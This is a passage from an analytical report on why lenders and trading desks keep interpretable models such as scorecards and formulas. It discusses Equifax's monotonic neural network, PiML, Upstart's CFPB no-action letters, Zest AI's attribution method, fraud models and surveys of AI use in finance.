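J.P. Morgan is the best-known user. Several of the method's developers worked there, and the trade publication Risk.net reported in 2019 that the bank was using machine learning to hedge part of its index options business. Index options are among the most heavily traded options, so the desk can compare the network's hedges with familiar ones and take over quickly if they look wrong. Supervising such a network would be much harder for a contract that rarely trades.

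### Why trading desks kept their formulas

Regulators had little to do with the original choice of derivatives pricing models. Traders were using the Black–Scholes formula in the 1970s, decades before the 2011 guidance on model risk. They used it to work out what to buy and sell to offset an option they had sold. A desk that prices all its contracts from one fitted model can also add up their risks. Competitors put some pressure on banks to price consistently, since they will trade against any bank that doesn't.

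Regulation and accounting rules now reinforce the habit. Accounting standards require banks to value contracts using observable market data as far as possible, which favours models fitted to traded prices. Validators must also review a model's conceptual soundness, which is much easier when they can check the model against theory. But none of these rules requires a formula with five parameters, and a network that copies such a formula can satisfy them fairly easily. Even if supervisors raised no questions about deep hedging, a bank's own traders and validators would, because they would have to decide how much money to risk on a hedge that no theory can confirm.

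## How lenders and credit bureaus have responded

A consumer lender often needs one model that satisfies its validators, its supervisors and the applicants it refuses. Few lenders publish the methods behind the models they use, so the best-documented responses come from credit bureaus, software vendors and a few lenders that wanted publicity. Their own accounts show what they built and the reasons they gave, but are weak evidence that it works.

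### Scorecards designed with machine learning

The approach that departs least from past practice is to keep the scorecard and let an algorithm help design it. CIO Dive reports that FICO uses AI to sort borrowers into similar groups and then to build more accurate scorecards whose results are easier to explain. Gerald Fahner of FICO described one way to do this in a 2018 conference paper. The developer trains a tree ensemble that need not be interpretable, then builds a scorecard for each group that approximates the ensemble's scores. The lender uses only the scorecards to score applicants.

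Separate scorecards for different groups of borrowers can capture interactions that a single scorecard would miss. For example, a recent enquiry might lower the score by 10 points for borrowers who have always paid on time and by 25 points for those who have missed a payment. Within each group, the lender can still find its reasons by subtraction. But if the second group's scores also start 40 points lower, that penalty doesn't appear in any row of the scorecard, so the lender has to remember to list the missed payment as a reason.

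VantageScore, a joint venture of the three main US credit bureaus, used machine learning in the version of its score announced in 2017, mainly to score people whose credit files showed no recent activity. A conventional scorecard relies heavily on recent balances and payments, which these files lack.

This approach leaves validators with a familiar table to check. That probably matters a great deal to a company that sells one score to thousands of lenders, each of which must justify using it.

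### Equifax's monotonic network

Equifax, one of the three bureaus, launched a neural network called NeuroDecision in March 2018 and described it as the first machine-learning credit scoring system that complied with regulation and that regulators had reviewed (Equifax, 2018). In December, it announced a US patent and said the product was already on the market (Equifax, 2018). According to CIO Dive, the company had difficulty with earlier neural networks because it could not produce explanations that people understood.

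The solution was a monotonic constraint, which lets each input move the score in only one direction. *Explainable AI in practice* (Miller, 2020) contrasts a scorecard, where each band adds a fixed number of points, such as 40, 60 or 75, with a flexible model, where the same band is worth different amounts to different people and, without a constraint, can even help one applicant and hurt another. Equifax's software removes the paths through the network that cause such reversals. A later patent, *Optimizing neural networks for generating analytical or predictive outputs* (Jordan, 2021), describes adjusting the network repeatedly until every input has a monotonic effect. The same network then supplies both the score and the reason codes, so the lender doesn't need a second model to explain the score.

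One established way to choose reason codes is "points below maximum", which measures how many points the applicant lost on each factor compared with the best possible value. That value is always at one end of the factor's range in a monotonic network, but it could be anywhere in an unconstrained one, so the reason codes could include "too few late payments".

The constraint does not settle how to count the lost points, though. Suppose a model deducts 40 points from anyone who has both high card utilisation and a short credit history, and 5 points for a late payment. This model is monotonic in all three factors. An applicant with all three problems is 45 points below the maximum, and the lender can measure each factor's share in two ways:

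| Factor | Points regained by fixing only this factor | Points a perfect applicant would lose from this factor alone |
|---|---|---|
| High utilisation | 40 | 0 |
| Short history | 40 | 0 |
| Late payment | 5 | 5 |

The first method identifies the two factors that matter, but it counts the 40 points twice. The second would list the late payment as the main reason and omit the other two. A lender that buys such a score should therefore ask the vendor which calculation produces the codes.

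Equifax's *NeuroDecision Technology and xAI for Credit Risk Management* (2024) claims that monotonic restrictions make a model "fully explainable and interpretable", both for individual decisions and as a whole. This goes too far, because the restrictions guarantee the direction of each effect but do not let people see which interactions the network has learned. The argument for restrictions is stronger against proxy models, which explain a neural network's decision with reasons taken from a different model. *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability* (2021), a conference paper, concludes that such reasons are illogical and would mislead consumers.

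It is also unclear how much weight the regulators' review deserves. Equifax's *summer of ai* describes many meetings with the Federal Reserve, the FDIC, the CFPB and other agencies. A regulator's attendance at a meeting is not approval of the product, and a lender that uses it is still responsible for the accuracy of its notices. Equifax later took the method to Spain's regulatory sandbox, a scheme for testing financial technology under supervision, to study how machine learning affects credit models using real data.

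FICO's researchers have also constrained neural networks by allowing each hidden neuron only a few inputs. If a neuron combines only utilisation and recent enquiries, an analyst can name it, plot its output and decide whether the combination makes sense. This exposes the interactions that monotonicity constraints leave hidden, but analysts still have to review every neuron.

### Wells Fargo's validators write their own software

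In 2022, Agus Sudjianto, who then led the model risk team responsible for checking Wells Fargo's models, and colleagues released PiML, a free Python toolbox for making models easier to check. It includes the Explainable Boosting Machine, GAMI-Net and the ReLU networks described earlier, as well as restricted versions of gradient boosting.

One of these limits every tree to a single split. Each tree $h_m$ then uses only one input, $j(m)$, so the sum of the trees separates into one curve for each input:

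$$F(x)=\sum_m \nu\,h_m(x_{j(m)})=\sum_j f_j(x_j).$$

If a gradient-boosted model limits each tree to two levels of splits, any path through a tree uses at most two inputs, and the developer can rewrite the model as a sum of curves and surfaces. A bank that already uses gradient boosting can therefore get an additive model by setting this limit and adding up the trees.

PiML also includes tests that work with any learning method. It searches for groups of borrowers whose outcomes a model predicts badly, adds small errors to the inputs to see how much the predictions change, and checks how accuracy changes as the mix of borrowers shifts. The toolbox includes SHAP and LIME, but its developers recommend models that need no separate explanation.

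The Wells Fargo validators who wrote the software said they wanted to make model development and validation easier, and anyone can inspect the software. No public list shows which of the bank's lending models use it, so outsiders cannot tell how much it changed the bank's modelling choices. Validators are supposed to criticise the developers' methods, which may be harder when the validators wrote the software.

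### Complex models explained afterwards

Upstart, a US company that runs a lending platform for banks and credit unions, moved much further from the scorecard. In its 2020 stock market filing, it reported that its models used more than 1,600 variables, including information about education and employment. At Upstart's request, the CFPB issued its first "no-action letter" to the company in September 2017. In the letter, bureau staff said they did not intend to act against Upstart under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act over its model. In return, Upstart had to share information about its lending and test for unfair outcomes.

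In 2019 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published results that Upstart had supplied. Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model would have, and the average interest rate on approved loans was 16% lower. The traditional model lacked both the machine learning and the extra data that Upstart's model used, so the results do not show how much of the improvement came from the learning method.

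Upstart received a second no-action letter from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2020, but asked the bureau to end it in June 2022 because it wanted to add many new variables to its model and the bureau needed time to review them. This is one of the few documented cases in which regulatory review delayed a change to a credit model. However, the review was voluntary, and Upstart could avoid it by giving up the letter. The company kept its complex model and still had to give reasons for refusals.

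After a consumer group raised concerns about the use of education data in Upstart's lending model, the company agreed in 2020 to let the law firm Relman Colfax monitor its lending for fairness. The monitor later found lower approval rates for Black applicants and looked for alternative models that would narrow the gap. When the final report came out in 2024, the firm and Upstart still disagreed about whether an alternative was accurate enough to adopt. The monitor's findings are better evidence about fairness than Upstart's own figures, but the monitor did not set out to check whether individual refusal notices were accurate.

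Zest AI sells credit models and the software to explain them, mainly to lenders. In August 2017, when it was called ZestFinance, it published the results of a joint study with Ford's finance arm. The companies said that machine learning predicted the risk of car loans better and could reduce losses, but this is weak evidence because it comes from a vendor and its customer. The harder problem was explaining a model that combined decision trees and neural networks.

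Zest's staff described a method for this in the 2019 paper *Generalized Integrated Gradients*. The ordinary version of integrated gradients moves in a straight line from a reference applicant $r$ to the refused applicant $x$ and adds up the model's slope along the way:

$$\phi_j=(x_j-r_j)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\big(r+t(x-r)\big)\,dt.$$

For the product model $x_1x_2$, with $r=(0,0)$ and $x=(1,1)$, the method assigns ½ to each input, as SHAP does. It fails on a tree because the tree's output is flat except where it jumps. If a tree adds four percentage points of risk once utilisation passes 80%, the slope is zero on both sides of that threshold, so the method attributes none of the increase to utilisation. Zest's version adds the jumps, and so attributes all four points to utilisation.

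Zest AI's product lets a lender explain a mixed model without training a proxy, but the reasons still depend on the reference applicant. The FinRegLab study, which included Zest AI, found that good tools could identify relevant factors in complex models. It did not rank the companies by name, so it supports the general approach more than Zest AI's product.

A lender can still face legal action if its explanations are inadequate. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle the Massachusetts attorney general's allegations that it had not tested its AI models for unfair outcomes and had sent inadequate notices to applicants it rejected. Earnest denied wrongdoing.

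### Fraud detection, marketing and trials

Lenders have used neural networks for decades where they do not have to explain their decisions to the customer. The software company HNC launched Falcon, a neural network system that scores card payments for fraud, in 1992. That was almost two decades before the 2011 guidance on model risk, and long before deep learning made neural networks popular. FICO acquired HNC in 2002 and still sells Falcon.

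Under Regulation B, refusing to authorise a payment at the till is not normally an adverse action, so the card issuer does not have to send a notice. US law forbids a bank to tell customers that it has reported them for suspected money laundering. *Regulating AI in the financial sector* (Crisanto, Leuterio and colleagues, 2024) cites HSBC's estimate that its AI tool finds two to four times as much suspicious activity as the previous system, with 60% fewer alerts. Investigators still need to know why the tool flagged an account, but they can examine the payments and decide for themselves.

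Fraud detection also suits neural networks because a bank has millions of payments to learn from and soon finds out which were fraudulent. But if the fraud model blocks a loan application, the applicant has been refused credit, so the lender has to give an accurate reason, such as being unable to verify the applicant's identity.

When lenders market credit cards, they do not send refusal notices to people who receive no offer, because those people have not applied. Fair lending law can still apply to how a lender chose its audience, so a network that leaves out certain districts without anyone noticing could cause the lender serious trouble.

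Banks rarely publicise neural networks that they run only as challenger models. The best evidence that many go no further is a survey of 43 financial institutions by the banking trade association IIF and the consulting firm EY (IIF and EY, 2022). A quarter of respondents were using machine learning for credit risk only in pilot projects. IIF and EY did not ask whether these pilots used neural networks, or how many later went into use.

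### Lenders that use networks for credit

Nubank is the clearest example of a lender making credit decisions with a neural network that processes customers' payments in sequence. In late 2025 it told investors that the technology had allowed it to raise credit card limits for customers in Brazil without taking more risk. Raising a limit is a credit decision, but it is easier to explain than a refusal, because customers whose limits go up are unlikely to demand a reason, and those whose limits stay the same may not know that the bank considered an increase.

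Brazilian law does not forbid such a model or require a notice like the American one. Under the country's data protection law, a customer can ask for a review of a decision based solely on automated processing, including one about their credit profile. The law originally required a person to carry out the review, but Brazil dropped that requirement in 2019. If the customer asks, the bank must clearly explain its criteria and procedures, but it may withhold trade secrets. If it does, the data protection authority may audit the system for discrimination. Nubank would need the central bank's approval to use the network to set its capital.

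Equifax's product is another kind of counterexample, because it operates under the American notice rules. Its network uses conventional bureau data and is constrained in a way that makes the reasons given for its decisions easier to defend. Japan's MUFG and Singapore's DBS are harder to classify, because Crisanto and colleagues list them among the banks that use AI to determine loan eligibility but do not identify the learning method.

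### What the surveys count

Surveys could show whether such cases are typical, but they usually cover AI or machine learning in general rather than specific methods. The most useful one on methods is *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. Its 118 respondents, including 50 UK banks, reported that 32% of their AI uses relied on gradient boosting and 10% on transformers, the type of network behind modern language models.

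The 32% covers every business area, including fraud detection and internal operations, so it is not the share of credit models that use boosting. A firm that does not regard its logistic regression as AI would leave it out, so the survey probably misses many scorecards. The survey does show that firms under British supervision widely use models that nobody can read from a table. Of the firms using AI, 81% used some method to explain it, and over half used three or more.

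The two regulators repeated the survey in 2026. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded and 86% used AI. Generative AI made up 56% of the systems they reported, which makes the overall figures even less informative about lending. Among the 105 firms that completed the full survey, 80% had deployed AI agents, but no more than 9% used or planned to use them for sensitive tasks such as approving customer outcomes.

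Another 2026 survey covers credit more directly. FT Longitude surveyed 300 bank executives in 31 countries in June and July, according to EconoTimes' *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance*.

| Survey | Respondents | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIF and EY, 2022 | 43 institutions worldwide | Machine learning in credit risk | 52% in use, 25% in pilots, 14% planned, 9% no plans |
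| Bank of England, 2024 | 118 UK firms | Method behind each AI use | 32% gradient boosting, 10% transformers |
| FT Longitude, reported by EconoTimes, 2026 | 300 bank executives | Autonomous AI decisions in credit or risk | 10% already, 76% expect them at scale within five years |

The last result is hard to reconcile with British firms' caution about agents. But the surveys asked different questions, and respondents to this one may have counted ordinary scorecards with automatic cut-offs, which also decide without a person. Two technology companies, SAS and Microsoft, also sponsored the survey. It found that 63% of executives would consider less transparent AI for better performance, which suggests that many feel constrained, but executives can say this in a survey without acting on it. None of these surveys measured how many lenders use a scorecard, a tree ensemble or a neural network to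 refuse applicants.

### Regulation and the other causes

Lenders say that explainability limits their use of machine learning. WatersTechnology's *Show your workings* reports that most banks have made limited use of it in core lending because they have difficulty explaining models to regulators and senior managers. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2025 edition of the IIF and EY survey in which explainability was the top AI issue that firms raised with supervisors. But not all explainability problems come from regulation, since senior managers would want to understand a model used to lend billions even if no rule required it.

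The Bank of England in fact classified explainability as a non-regulatory constraint. Its respondents rated several obstacles to using AI:

| Constraint | Large | Medium | Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of talent and skills | 25% | 32% | 24% |
| Data protection and privacy rules | 23% | 29% | 10% |
| Safety, security and robustness | 19% | 32% | 30% |
| Transparency and explainability | 16% | 38% | 25% |

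About four in five firms considered explainability some kind of constraint, and about as many said this of skills and safety. More firms rated a shortage of skills as a large constraint than rated explainability as one. For credit risk, IIF and EY identified explainability, IT infrastructure, supervisory considerations and data quality as the four main challenges. Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services*, a law firm's summary of a global survey, also lists poor data, old systems and a lack of skilled staff as persistent obstacles.

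Old software gives lenders a practical reason to keep scorecards. A lender can enter a scorecard's table of points into software written decades ago, but a neural network may need hundreds of inputs within seconds from databases that were never connected. If the upgrade cost $3 million and a more accurate model saved $400,000 a year, the lender would need more than seven years to recover its money, and would probably keep the scorecard even if regulators had no objection.

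Ordinary neural networks predict no better than tree ensembles on the usual tabular credit data, so a lender has little reason to use one under any rules. The rarity of these networks is therefore poor evidence of the effect of regulation. Better evidence would come from lenders that hold long payment histories for their borrowers, where networks seem to have a real advantage, and from the choice between scorecards and trees.

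Regulation probably did more to keep lenders using scorecards than to make them adopt scorecards in the first place, as with insurers' tariffs and traders' formulas. Fair Isaac, as FICO was then called, sold its first credit scoring system in 1958, well before Congress required lenders to explain refusals. The explanation rules then developed around scorecards, and the methods described in the commentary on Regulation B fit scorecards especially well.

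The best existing comparison is between credit and money laundering checks at the same institutions, where the two share much of their technology and staff. IIF and EY found that 52% of institutions used machine learning for credit risk and 51% for money laundering. If the duty to explain refusals kept machine learning out of credit, the first figure should be much lower. But the two uses also differ in their data and in how much they benefit from a better model, and each percentage has a standard error of about 8 points. The survey also counts a bank as using machine learning if it uses a random forest to choose inputs for a scorecard. The comparison is therefore evidence against a broad effect on machine learning, but provides little evidence about the type of model that decides applications.

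The $30 billion threshold in the April 2026 guidance offers a better test. A researcher could compare banks slightly below it with banks slightly above it, before and after the change. Suppose the share that use complex models to decide applications rises from 20% to 35% among the smaller banks and from 20% to 25% among the larger ones. The estimated effect is

$$(35-20)-(25-20)=10\text{ percentage points}.$$

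All these banks must still send adverse action notices, so the result would isolate the effect of supervision. It might understate that effect, because the larger banks also got more freedom in April and a small bank that adopts complex models may fall under the guidance again. Getting the result would take a few years, since banks are slow to replace credit models.

A researcher could isolate the effect of the notices by comparing two decisions within one bank. A US bank must give a reason when it refuses a customer's request for a higher card limit, but not when it raises a limit without a request. Both decisions concern existing customers whose payments the bank can see. If many banks used a neural network for unrequested increases and a scorecard for requests, the duty to give reasons would be the most likely explanation.

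The most direct evidence would come from banks' model inventories and validation reports, which could show how often a bank rejected a more accurate model and whether the stated reason was explainability, cost or unreliable data. Examiners can ask for these records, but no public data set of them exists. Even a count of the methods that large lenders use to refuse applicants would help.
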